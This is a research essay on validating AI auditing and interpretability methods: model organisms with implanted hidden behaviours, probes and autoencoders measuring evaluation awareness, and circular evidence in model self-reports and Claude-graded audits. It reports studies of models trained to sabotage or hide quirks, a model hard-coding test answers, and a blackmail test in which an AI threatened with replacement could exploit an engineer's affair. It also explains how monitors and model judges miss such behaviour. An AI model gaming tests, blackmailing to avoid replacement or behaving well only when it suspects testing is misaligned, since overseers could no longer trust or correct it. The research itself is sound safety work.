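*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested an NLA built for one model on fine-tuned versions of that model. With most lightly fine-tuned versions, reconstruction was about as good as before or better. With a version of Qwen trained on trillions of further tokens, mostly code, reconstruction was too poor for the NLA to be usable. Versions of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to guard a secret word were in between, with FVE falling by at most 0.10 on neutral prompts but by 0.24 to 0.39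 on prompts about the secret. Reconstruction deteriorated most on the prompts an auditor would care about, because fine-tuning had changed the activations most there.

Model organisms can also be easier to read than the models they stand for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 organisms, including models trained to believe false facts, give harmful advice or love cats. They ran each organism and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

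δ = average of (h_organism − h_original).

These texts were unrelated to the trained trait, yet δ revealed it. When the researchers inserted δ into a prompt with Patchscopes, the cat-loving model's likely next words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding δ to an organism's activations made it write text that resembled its fine-tuning data. An AI agent that received these results and could ask each model five questions identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without these results identified it for 39%, though it could ask 50 questions.

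The likely cause is that the fine-tuning examples all share a theme, so a model can predict them better by representing that theme all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this by resetting the organism's activation along δ to its original value. In all three models tested, this made the organism worse at predicting its fine-tuning data, and in two it made the organism better at predicting ordinary text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no readable traces. A method that does well on narrow organisms may be detecting this constant theme, and would lose its signal on a model whose trait came from broader training.

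### Organisms made in several ways

Until we know which model organisms are realistic, using several kinds is a reasonable precaution. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour was trained with either example conversations or documents describing it, followed by one of two kinds of training against confessing, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The table shows how much the agent's success rate changed, in percentage points, when it also had a tool that reads or alters activations, averaged over five such tools.

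| How the behaviour was implanted | Weaker training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | About 0 | −3.8 |

A team that had tested only the models in the top left cell would have concluded that the tools help. Across all 56 models, the best-performing tool raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. It needs no access to activations and uses another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue.

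These figures measure a tool together with the agent using it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The SAE surfaced features for competitive programming, a good clue, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Some tools hurt the agent's performance by producing false leads. When the agent steered models towards honesty, the models often produced false confessions, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. None of the tools subtracted the original model's activations, the method Minder and colleagues used to find their traces, so *AuditBench* does not show that this method would fail on its harder models.

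Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models are still narrow fine-tunes. They also did not remove any quirks Llama already had, so an agent that discovered one would have received no credit. Researchers who train a trait into a model know that the trait is there, but they don't know that the model has no others.

### What organisms are good for

Despite these problems, a method's failure on an easy model organism is usually informative. If a method cannot find a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model with a narrow dataset, there is little reason to trust it on a model whose aims nobody chose. Developers can also use model organisms to measure how often a whole audit succeeds. In one such test, an Anthropic agent uncovered seven of ten implanted behaviours.

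Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave their audit a deliberately easy test. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic without teaching them to hide it. A person working with an automated agent identified all three and did not flag two benign models used as controls. With so few models, these perfect scores are consistent with a detection rate as low as 37% (0.37³ ≈ 0.05) and a false-alarm rate as high as 78% (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Treutlein and colleagues claim only that their audit would probably catch current Claude models if they were *overtly* trying to sabotage the company. A failure would have been more decisive, because an audit that missed an overt saboteur would be hard to defend.

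However, failure on an odd organism can lead a researcher to reject a good instrument. A detector for strategic deception might correctly raise no alarm on the model that answers Alice wrongly, because that model may have no plan to detect. Before counting a miss against a method, the researcher needs evidence that the organism has the trait in the sense the claim requires, such as evidence that its behavior extends to biases that training never rewarded.

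Making organisms more realistic can weaken that evidence. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the data used to fine-tune models on false facts. Even one part web text to ten parts fine-tuning data made the traces much fainter, and with equal parts no agent could reliably identify the subject. But the models also believed the false facts less firmly, especially the smallest Llama. If a method finds nothing in such a model, the trait may be harder to detect, or it may be weaker.

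## How can a reading be checked when the truth cannot be observed?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's belief that it is being tested. The developers of Claude Opus 4.6 want to measure it because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. When researchers train a trait into a model, the training data is at least some evidence that the trait is there, but no record shows whether Opus 4.6 believes it is being tested. Researchers therefore have to validate any measure of evaluation awareness without a single case in which they know the true value.

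To know that any procedure measures X, we need to know how X behaves, but we learn how X behaves by measuring it. Philosophers call this the *problem of coordination*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we cannot answer "What counts as a measurement of X?" and "What is X?" independently of each other. One early proposal was to settle this by definition, such as by declaring that mercury expands evenly with temperature. This makes the choice of standard look arbitrary and permanent, but scientists choose standards for empirical reasons and later replace them with better ones.

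### How thermometry got out of the circle

*Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) describes how people went from ranking things by touch to using thermometers. Someone noticed that fluids expand when things feel hotter, which led to the thermoscope, a device that shows whether a fluid has expanded or shrunk but has no numbers. People had reason to trust it because it mostly agreed with touch, and they then used it to correct touch. For example, caves feel cooler in summer than in winter, but a thermoscope shows that they are warmer in summer. People trusted the thermoscope over touch in such cases because its readings were more regular across occasions and observers. Adding a numerical scale turned it into a thermometer and allowed people to compare one device with another.

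Hasok Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. Each stage starts from the previous one and corrects some of its errors, so the first stage only has to be good enough to start the second. The reasoning is still circular, but this does no harm as long as theory and instruments fit together better with each stage.

Chang and Isaac disagree about how to interpret this improvement. Chang holds that we can judge it only by standards such as consistency and precision, since nobody can compare a thermometer's reading with temperature itself. Isaac replies that some agreements would be very hard to get unless the methods were measuring something real. Early in the twentieth century, physicists calculated the number of particles in a mole of a substance from the jittering of small grains in a liquid, the charge on oil drops, the radiation of hot bodies and the blue of the sky. Their results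 agreed, even though the methods relied on different theories and none assumed the answer.

All four methods assumed that matter consists of particles, so Isaac claims this kind of support only for the number. Similarly, agreement between a probe and a verbalizer about which transcripts show more evaluation awareness would support the ranking. But if the researchers had assumed that the ranked property is a belief when they named both instruments, the agreement would not show that it is one.

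### Fechner's unit of sensation

In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner tried to measure something even less accessible than temperature, the intensity of a sensation. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, examines how he dealt with the circle. Fechner started from a finding by Ernst Heinrich Weber, that the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can notice is a constant fraction of the stimulus:

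ΔR / R = c.

Fechner took this *just noticeable difference* as his unit. Suppose that c is 0.02 for lifted weights. A person holding 100 grams notices a change at 102 grams, then at 104.04, and so on. The number of steps from a weight R₀ to a weight R is

n = log(R / R₀) / log(1 + c),

so going from 100 to 200 grams takes 35 steps, and going from 200 to 400 takes another 35. If every step adds the same amount of sensation, each doubling of the weight adds an equal amount, and sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

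The result holds only if the steps feel equal and can be added up. Fechner had no independent way to check either assumption, and critics said so at once. Luchetti points to a third, less noticed assumption, that all people share the same physiology. Fechner experimented mainly on himself. Repeating each comparison many times let him average out lapses of judgement, but could not reveal whether other people's senses worked differently. He relied on this assumption instead of standardising his instrument, the human body.

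In the 1950s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to judge when one weight felt half as heavy as another, or one sound twice as loud. Comparing these judgements with counts of just noticeable differences showed that those differences are not equal steps in sensation. A different formula replaced Fechner's for many of the senses. Luchetti still considers Fechner's scale a successful first iteration, because its predictions were precise enough for others to refute.

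Luchetti does not extend this generous standard to psychology as a whole. Fechner could at least put a known weight in someone's hand, but a questionnaire about anxiety has no such physical quantity to relate its scores to. Researchers who study evaluation awareness fall between these two cases. They control every word of the prompt, but they have no scale on which one prompt gives a model twice as much reason as another to suspect a test.

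### Testing a network of predictions

In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a method for properties of this kind, *construct validation*. A construct is a theoretical property such as intelligence or anxiety. The researcher first writes down how it should relate to other properties and to observable behaviour, which Cronbach and Meehl called a *nomological network*, and then tests whether the measure behaves as the network predicts. For evaluation awareness, a first network might contain these predictions:

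- Readings are higher on published tests than in real use.
- They fall when someone makes a test prompt more realistic.
- They rise when the model receives credible evidence that it is in a test.
- They predict changes in behaviour.
- They stay low in a real conversation that happens to be about testing.

The predictions have to be tested together, because confirming any one of them is only weak evidence. A detector of multiple-choice questions, for example, would satisfy the first two. A single failed prediction is also ambiguous, since the measure, the theory or the experiment could be at fault, but the pattern of successes and failures narrows down which.

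*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how 35 open-weight models responded to harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18% of the plain requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13%, which fits the idea that models behave better when they suspect a test. But telling them that the situation was real also lowered compliance, to 12%. If one belief about being tested controlled compliance, the two framings should have had opposite effects. Perhaps both made the models treat the answer as important.

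Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends the method for language models and points out that a researcher can run a model on as many tests as the budget allows, whereas psychologists struggle to get the same people to take dozens. Having a theory to test is harder. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova complains that psychologists who measure happiness often skip the theory and rely on what respondents ordinarily mean by the word, which turns validation into a technical exercise. The same complaint applies to validating a measure of evaluation awareness by checking only that it is higher on benchmarks.

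### Two properties, two methods

*Convergent* evidence is agreement between different methods that measure the same property. Agreement alone can give false confidence, so in 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske called for *discriminant* evidence as well, which shows that measures of different properties agree less strongly. They put both in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

Suppose a probe and a verbalizer each score 500 transcripts for both evaluation awareness and recognition that a request is harmful. The invented table below gives the correlations among the four sets of scores, with reliabilities in brackets.

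| | Probe, awareness | Probe, harm | Verbalizer, awareness | Verbalizer, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, awareness | (0.90) | | | |
| Probe, harm | 0.62 | (0.88) | | |
| Verbalizer, awareness | 0.45 | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
| Verbalizer, harm | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.55 | (0.82) |

The two methods correlate at 0.45 on awareness and at 0.50 on harm. Alone, these figures would seem to be decent convergent evidence. Campbell and Fiske's rules, which *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) applies to ergonomic assessments, require two further comparisons. The figures should exceed the correlations between different properties measured by different methods, and they do (0.28 and 0.30). They should also exceed the correlations between different properties measured by the same method, but those are higher, at 0.62 and 0.55.

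Awareness and harm may be associated in reality, since many safety tests contain harmful requests. But a real association should also appear across methods, where it is only about 0.3. The additional association within each method probably comes from the method itself. For instance, both probes may respond to stiff, formal wording, and the verbalizer may mention tests and harm whenever a text is unusual.

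*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the procedure to 56 AI benchmarks to test whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models more alike than benchmarks for different concepts do. Nayan and colleagues made a similar comparison across up to 36 models, using six measures related to evaluation awareness. Only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was significant. Models that were better at telling test transcripts from real ones did not do better when the researchers controlled for format (correlation −0.18), and did not have a stronger internal signal as measured by a probe (−0.11). Nayan and colleagues conclude that evaluation awareness is at least three loosely connected things.

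The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the count suggests. With about 35 models, a correlation must reach about 0.33 to be significant, so the study could easily miss modest relationships. Thirteen of the 37 models did no better than chance at distinguishing test transcripts from real ones, and the differences among those models are mostly noise. Some of the six measures, such as how easily rewording a prompt disrupts a model's answers, were not designed to measure awareness itself.

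Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared two measures of evaluation awareness prompt by prompt in six open-weight models. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. A language-model judge scored each response from 0 to 3 for how much awareness of a test it showed. The correlation between probe and judge did not exceed 0.19 in any model or layer, and in four of the six models the highest correlation was below what a random direction produced.

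This apparent failure to converge may reflect the study's design, which made convergence hard to detect. All the prompts in this comparison came from one honesty benchmark, so the models' level of suspicion may have varied little among them. The judge also gave at least 93.9% of each model's responses a score of 0, which left little variation for a probe to track. When Heidari and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations of four models, the average judge score rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. The direction therefore influences what models write about tests, even though natural variation along it did not predict when they would write about them.

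### Does the property have to exist?

Borsboom requires that the measured property exist and cause the readings. This counts against construct validation, because a measure can fit a network of correlations without meeting that requirement. For example, a calendar correlates with thermometer readings, heating bills and ice-cream sales much as a measure of outdoor temperature should. But a cold day in July does not change the calendar's date, so the calendar does not measure temperature.

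Freiesleben considers this requirement too demanding for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, and interpretability research has mostly found mechanisms for narrower things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. People could still use the word "reasoning" to predict what a model will do, since a network of relations gives the word enough meaning for that.

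This is a reasonable defence of benchmarks, whose users mainly care about behaviour. It does not support the claim that Claude believed it was in a test and kept quiet, since that claim is about an internal state. Interpretability researchers are at least better placed than psychologists to meet Borsboom's condition, because they can change an activation and see how the reading changes.

A measure can also be sound when the property it measures is not worth naming. Stone (2022), in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, separates *construct validity*, a property of a measure in relation to a construct, from *construct legitimacy*, a property of the construct itself. Star signs, for example, can be measured very well. A birth certificate and a parent's memory will agree almost perfectly, and neither measures height or income by mistake. But a star sign explains nothing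 about a person's character. If Nayan and colleagues are right, "evaluation awareness" may have a milder version of this problem, with one name covering several states that have different causes and effects.

### Reading evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are verbalizers that learn by reconstructing activations, and their output often contains false claims. In Anthropic's work on NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure whether a model believes it is being tested. They accept that this belief cannot be observed, so they changed things that should raise or lower it and checked whether the NLA's readings changed as expected.

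For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether each description showed awareness of a test. Its judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they had graded by hand. They counted a transcript as aware if the language model found awareness in any of its 50 descriptions.

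The researchers first compared tests with real use. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic staff using the company's coding agent, and the researchers took this rate as an approximate noise floor. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in its responses. Claude's written responses showed awareness of a test in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation.

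The second manipulation was steering. The researchers made a vector by subtracting the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a matched prompt saying that the model was being tested. They then added or subtracted this vector at every layer while Claude responded. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the readings and subtracting it lowered them. In three further evaluations from an earlier audit, subtracting more of the vector steadily reduced both the readings and Claude's own remarks about testing.

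For the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Readings stayed the same or fell on all eleven. However, several of the differences were within noise, and awareness on some evaluations was already too low to fall much.

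Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect evaluation awareness that a model does not express. They add that the readings are relative and uncalibrated, so a reading of 20% does not mean that Claude believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The rule of counting a transcript if any of 50 descriptions qualifies shows why. If each description independently had a 1% chance of mentioning a test, the method would flag

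1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

of transcripts, and at 2% it would flag 64%. With 500 tokens per transcript instead of 50, nearly every transcript would count as aware.

The noise floor is also uncertain. Two transcripts out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a reading of 6% or 7% may not differ from real use.

### The blackmail test

In one of the evaluations, Claude learns from a company's emails that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and that Kyle is having an affair. The evaluation tests whether Claude will use the affair to blackmail him. In one transcript, Claude declined without mentioning any suspicion, but an NLA description included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

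Across the evaluation as a whole, though, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than Claude's own words did. This was the one evaluation on which Claude often said it suspected a test, so it was the best opportunity to compare the NLA with other evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the shortfall to sampling, since a sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand will usually miss the passage in which Claude voices its suspicion.

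Sampling cannot be the whole explanation, because descriptions of tokens right next to such a passage did not mention a test. The information may have been in a layer the NLA does not read, or the NLA may have omitted it. Either way, a low reading is poor evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

The result also limits the relative comparisons that the researchers recommend. A thermoscope has no scale, but it can still show which of two rooms is warmer. Similarly, the NLA measure can compare two versions of the same evaluation if the responses are of similar length. Comparing different evaluations is riskier because their responses may differ in length. If a model represents its suspicion at only a few tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens is less likely to include one of them when the response is longer.

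### What else the three manipulations changed

Šekrst and Geld accept that the three manipulations show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they object to calling this state a belief. They think a state that represented how artificial a prompt is, or whether it has the format of a benchmark, would have changed in the same way.

This is clearly right for two of the manipulations. Tests differ from real use in wording, length and subject as well as in purpose. The edit that made the chemistry question more realistic removed the answer letters and added a chatty opening, so a detector of exam questions would also have given a lower reading.

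Steering is a different case because the prompt stayed the same. But the steering vector is the difference between a text about testing and a text about something else, so it may carry the topic of testing without the belief "this is a test". Adding it at every layer also puts it directly into the activation that the NLA describes, so a change in the description is weak evidence that the NLA tracks beliefs the model forms on its own. The drop in Claude's own remarks about testing is better evidence, because it shows that the vector affects the model's behavior as well as the NLA's descriptions. But removing the topic of testing from the model's activations would also make it write less about tests.

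All three results can therefore be explained by a single rival hypothesis, that the NLA produces its report whenever Claude represents something test-like in the text. The belief hypothesis and this rival predict the same changes, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, and more manipulations of the same kind would not raise it.

Some details of the study favour the rival explanation. The two coding transcripts that set the noise floor were both conversations about designing evaluations, in which nobody was testing Claude. One description that counted as aware contained the words "Consistent with swebench task format", which name a well-known coding benchmark. That description could reflect recognition of the benchmark's format without any belief that a test was under way.

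### Separating a benchmark's look from a belief

When two explanations fit the same observations, a researcher can decide between them by testing a case where their predictions differ. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with his hoof. A commission of experts was satisfied that he could. Giving him more sums would not have helped, because a horse that read the questioner's posture would have answered those correctly too. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans with questioners who did not know the answer, and Hans failed, as the posture explanation predicted.

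Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, looked for such cases with evaluation-awareness probes on Llama 3.1 8B. These probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and user chats, so format and purpose always go together in the training data. Devbunova separated them by having another model rewrite real user requests as benchmark questions, and by using the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark as tests that look like chat. Devbunova trained a standard probe on the usual two groups and a "paired" probe on all four. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

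| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on the standard probe, so it was detecting the layout of the requests rather than their style.

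The experiment is strong evidence against the standard probe but weak evidence for the paired one, whose perfect score in the last row is suspicious. The first line of an everyday dialogue gives a model no reason to think that it is in a test, so a probe that measured this belief should have scored low there. Both "real use" groups came from the same collection of user chats, so the paired probe may have learned to recognise that collection.

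Nayan and colleagues used the same four groups to test whether models themselves could tell evaluations from real use. The best of 32 models reached an AUROC of only 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.68 on ordinary transcripts to 0.51.

A test of the NLA measure would need prompts on which format, topic and belief come apart. The following four would do it.

| Prompt | If the reading tracks format | If it tracks the topic of testing | If it tracks belief |
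|---|---|---|---|
| A published benchmark question | High | Low | High |
| A student's old exam question, sent while revising | High | Low | Low |
| An engineer's request for help in writing a benchmark | Low | High | Low |
| An ordinary request with a hidden sign that it is a test | Low | Low | High |

Real user traffic should contain plenty of the second and third kinds. The fourth is the most important, and researchers would have to build it. They could invent two meaningless tags for the system prompt and train two copies of a model on documents about them. One copy would learn that developers attach the first tag to tests and the second to real conversations, and the other copy would learn the reverse. Both copies would receive exactly the same requests, so if the readings followed what each copy had learned about the tags, format, wording and topic could not explain the difference.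 Researchers should read both copies with the same NLA, trained on the original model so that it could not have learned the tags' meanings itself.

The researchers would also need evidence that the training had produced the belief. They could teach both copies that emails sent during tests never reach anyone, then check whether each copy is less careful with an email when it sees the tag it associates with tests.

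The experiment would need one more control, because a tag that means "test" could lead Claude to represent the concept of testing without believing that the present conversation is a test. In some conversations with the real-use tag, the user could quote the test tag and ask what it is for. If readings rose in those conversations too, developers could still use the NLA to find transcripts in which Claude represents testing in some way, but they could not conclude from the readings that Claude believes it is being tested.

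## When does a system's description of itself become circular evidence?

Agreement between methods supports a claim only if the methods could have disagreed. If a probe, a verbalizer and a model's own statements all draw on one source, their agreement may show only that they share that source. Journalists and intelligence analysts use the term *circular reporting* for the mistake of treating a report as independent confirmation of a statement when the report derives from that statement.

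The American writer Alex Haley grew up with a family story about an ancestor named Kunta Kinte, who lived near the Gambia River until slavers kidnapped him. While researching his novel *Roots* (1976), Haley told the story to Gambian experts, who looked for a griot, or oral historian, who might know of Kinte. They found Kebba Fofana, whose account closely matched the family's. It later emerged that Fofana was not a true griot and that he had retold the story Haley gave the experts.

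### What a copied report is worth

Suppose a claim has a 10% probability of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. A source reports in favour of the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so each favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 4. The evidential value of three such reports depends on how they are related.

| Three reports in favour | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the claim |
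|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 88% |
| The second and third each have an even chance of being a copy of the first | 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9 | 50% |
| The second and third are copies of the first | 4 | 31% |
| The source would have made the report either way | 1 | 10% |

The 1.5 in the second row comes from averaging the two possibilities. The second report appears with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false, and 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

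The last row is the most relevant to language models because a developer can train a model to make a statement whether or not it is true.

### Training a model on its own description

Anthropic trains its Claude models on documents about what Claude is like. The main one, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), sets out the character and values that Anthropic wants Claude to have. It describes Claude as curious, warm and committed to honesty, and as possibly unsure whether its introspective reports are accurate. Anthropic hopes that Claude will read the document and "recognize much of itself in it". A model that describes itself in these terms may be right, but after this training it would probably do so even if the description were wrong.

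A model's description of itself sometimes repeats text from its training. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. The circularity can also span several generations of models. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude models commented on drafts of the constitution and often supplied first-draft text, so a new model that agrees with the constitution may be agreeing with an older model.

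Models' self-descriptions are a large part of the welfare assessments in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers four sets of interviews. Claude Opus 4.6 conducted about 850 automated interviews, and Anthropic's researchers conducted others manually and gave the model more information about its situation. A psychiatrist spent about 20 hours with the model, and Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation, conducted 259 manual interviews. In Anthropic's view, Eleos's assessment largely corroborates Anthropic's findings.

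The agreement among the four sets of answers shows that the model responds similarly to different interviewers. But every answer came from a version of one model with largely the same training, so the sets are more like copies of one report than four independent reports. Eleos found that the model's behaviour and stated beliefs closely reflected the constitution's section on Claude's nature.

Anthropic gives several reasons for trusting Mythos Preview's self-reports slightly more than those of earlier models. Opus 4.6 began 54% of its answers about its circumstances with "This is a question I", whereas no five-word sequence recurred in more than 8% of Mythos Preview's answers. Leading questions from interviewers also swayed Mythos Preview less than they had swayed most earlier models. These results are evidence against recitation of memorised sentences, but the model could still have learned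 the content of a description and be rewording it each time, because a well-learned description would also survive rephrasing and pressure.

In every automated interview, Mythos Preview expressed great uncertainty about whether it is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally. To find the likely origin of the model's hedging about its experiences, Anthropic used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. This often retrieved character-training data about uncertainty over consciousness, but it also retrieved more varied examples, so the model was not simply repeating a script. The hedging may be appropriate, as Anthropic thinks, but its frequency is not evidence that the model examined its own states and found them unclear.

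Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later model Claude Opus 5 applies similar reasoning to the model's doubts about its self-reports. In automated interviews, 96.9% of the model's responses included a warning that its self-reports are unreliable, and 74.1% raised the possibility that it was positive only because of its training. Anthropic considers the concern valid but doesn't treat the model's mention of it as evidence of distortion, since the training data may contain more discussion of the problem.

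Reassuring answers should also carry less weight as evidence. Opus 5 rated its circumstances at 4.66 on average, where 4 is neutral and 5 is mildly positive, but its training promoted a settled and secure character, which could have influenced the rating. Anthropic has other evidence, such as the emotional tone of the model's transcripts in training and deployment, but the same training could have influenced that too.

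A model's self-report can also come from something it reads during the interview. Opus 5's estimates of the probability that it is a moral patient averaged 41% in the automated interviews and ranged from 15% to 35% in three longer interviews with access to internal documents. Anthropic suspects that the model anchored on the published answers of an earlier model, Mythos 5, which averaged 24%. Three interviews are too few to establish the cause, but agreement between the two models' estimates would be poor evidence for either.

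### When training makes the description true

A loop between a description and a model can be harmless, or even the purpose of training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving well. They then gave the models ordinary chat training and ran the blackmail test involving the engineer Kyle. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and the constitution does not directly mention such scenarios.

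The description of Claude as ethical had therefore become more accurate. The evidence for this is the change in behaviour, and the model's agreement with the description adds little. If such training gives 60% of models a certain trait but teaches all of them to claim it, the probability that a model claiming the trait has it is still 60%.

A model's description of itself is stronger evidence when it contradicts the training documents than when it matches them. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of having a trait, and that 99% of models with the trait and 90% of those without it describe themselves as the documents do. A matching description raises the probability to only 62%, but a conflicting one lowers it to 13%. Even disagreement needs careful interpretation in Claude's case, because Anthropic invites Claude in the constitution to question anything in it.

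Kutasov and colleagues note that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it. Among their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also tended to give better answers to open-ended questions and score better on the blackmail test, so the training did more than teach recitation. The correlation is weaker evidence that a model's self-description predicts its behaviour, because the models received different amounts of document training, and more training could have improved each score separately.

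They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and that the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. A question about "Claude" may therefore partly test what a model has learned about a character.

### One family as subject, instrument and judge

Evidence can also become circular when related models produce the behaviour, collect the readings and grade the results. In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos Preview, an investigator model creates a situation, the target responds, and a grader scores the transcript. Anthropic used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as investigators and graders, and averaged the results. In a separate test of how well Mythos Preview follows the constitution, Opus 4.6 graded about 1,000 transcripts using the relevant passages. Claude models had also helped write the constitution, so related models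 contributed to the standard as well as the behaviour and the grades.

The instrument can also be related to the model it measures, since a natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts out as copies of that model. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 could leave notes for its later sessions, and NLA descriptions from those moments mentioned "self-preservation". The term might reflect how Opus 5 represented the notes, or how a copy of Opus 5 tends to describe an AI system that leaves notes for itself.

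Anthropic tested whether Claude judges favour transcripts attributed to Claude. The researchers showed the judges transcripts of an AI agent's work, some of which included unacceptable actions. They attributed the transcripts either to Claude or to another company's model, but a weaker model that was not among the judges had written them all. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably more lenient scores when the transcripts were attributed to Claude, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in three of four variants. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and for an earlier version of Mythos Preview it was below 0.1 and not statistically significant.

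These results make deliberate or accidental favouritism towards the name "Claude" an unlikely explanation for the newer models' good grades. But the design did not measure any effect of a judge recognising its own style, and it could not reveal errors that judge and subject share. Anthropic acknowledges that a model may score well because it reasons like its grader, but doubts that this had much effect on the constitution scores, citing an earlier test of self-preference. If that test also varied only the claimed author, it does not address this problem.

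A judge model that shares the errors of the model it audits can miss exactly the cases the audit is meant to find. Suppose a model faces 100 situations in which it could do something wrong. It correctly identifies the wrong action in 90 and avoids it, but misbehaves in the other ten because it classifies the wrong action as acceptable. A judge that makes the same errors would be right about 90% of the situations in a general test, but would flag none of the ten bad transcripts. An unrelated judge with the same accuracy and randomly distributed errors would flag about nine. Averaging the scores of two Claude judges would not help if both made the same errors as the model.

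Evidence can still be circular when an outsider helps to gather it. The psychiatrist who assessed Mythos Preview also designed a 475-prompt test for psychological defences such as denial and rationalisation. Mythos Preview showed a defence in 2% of its responses, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4, but another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, scored the responses.

### Probes trained on a model's statements

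A probe trained on a model's self-reports can seem to confirm them when it has only learned to predict them. In a hypothetical study, researchers ask a model 1,000 questions about its circumstances and label each activation "content" or "discontent" based on the model's answer. They train a probe that predicts the model's answers to new questions with 95% accuracy, and conclude that the model's internal states confirm its reports.

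A probe trained to predict a model's statements that it is content could be just as accurate if the model had learned from documents to call itself content and had no corresponding state. The network has to compute an answer before writing it, so its activations are likely to contain that answer. Testing the probe on new questions does not help, because those labels also come from the model's statements. The probe would become informative if it sometimes disagreed with the model's answer and the model's later choices agreed with the probe. Zhang and colleagues' falsification probe did not have this problem, because its labels came from comparing the agent's report with a record of its actions.

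Anthropic also avoided training on self-reports when it built emotion probes for Mythos Preview, instead using activations from stories whose characters experience specified emotions. It then asked the model 450 questions about its circumstances and applied the probes to the token just before each answer. The probe scores correlated with the emotions that a language-model judge found in the answers, which Anthropic cites as another reason for slightly more confidence in the self-reports.

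The two measures are less independent than their training suggests. Anthropic found in earlier research that activity at this token predicts the emotional content of the following text, so the probe and the judge may be measuring the same answer before and after the model writes it. The probes also respond to any character's emotions, so the two measures should agree in the same way when a model is about to write a sad character's lines.

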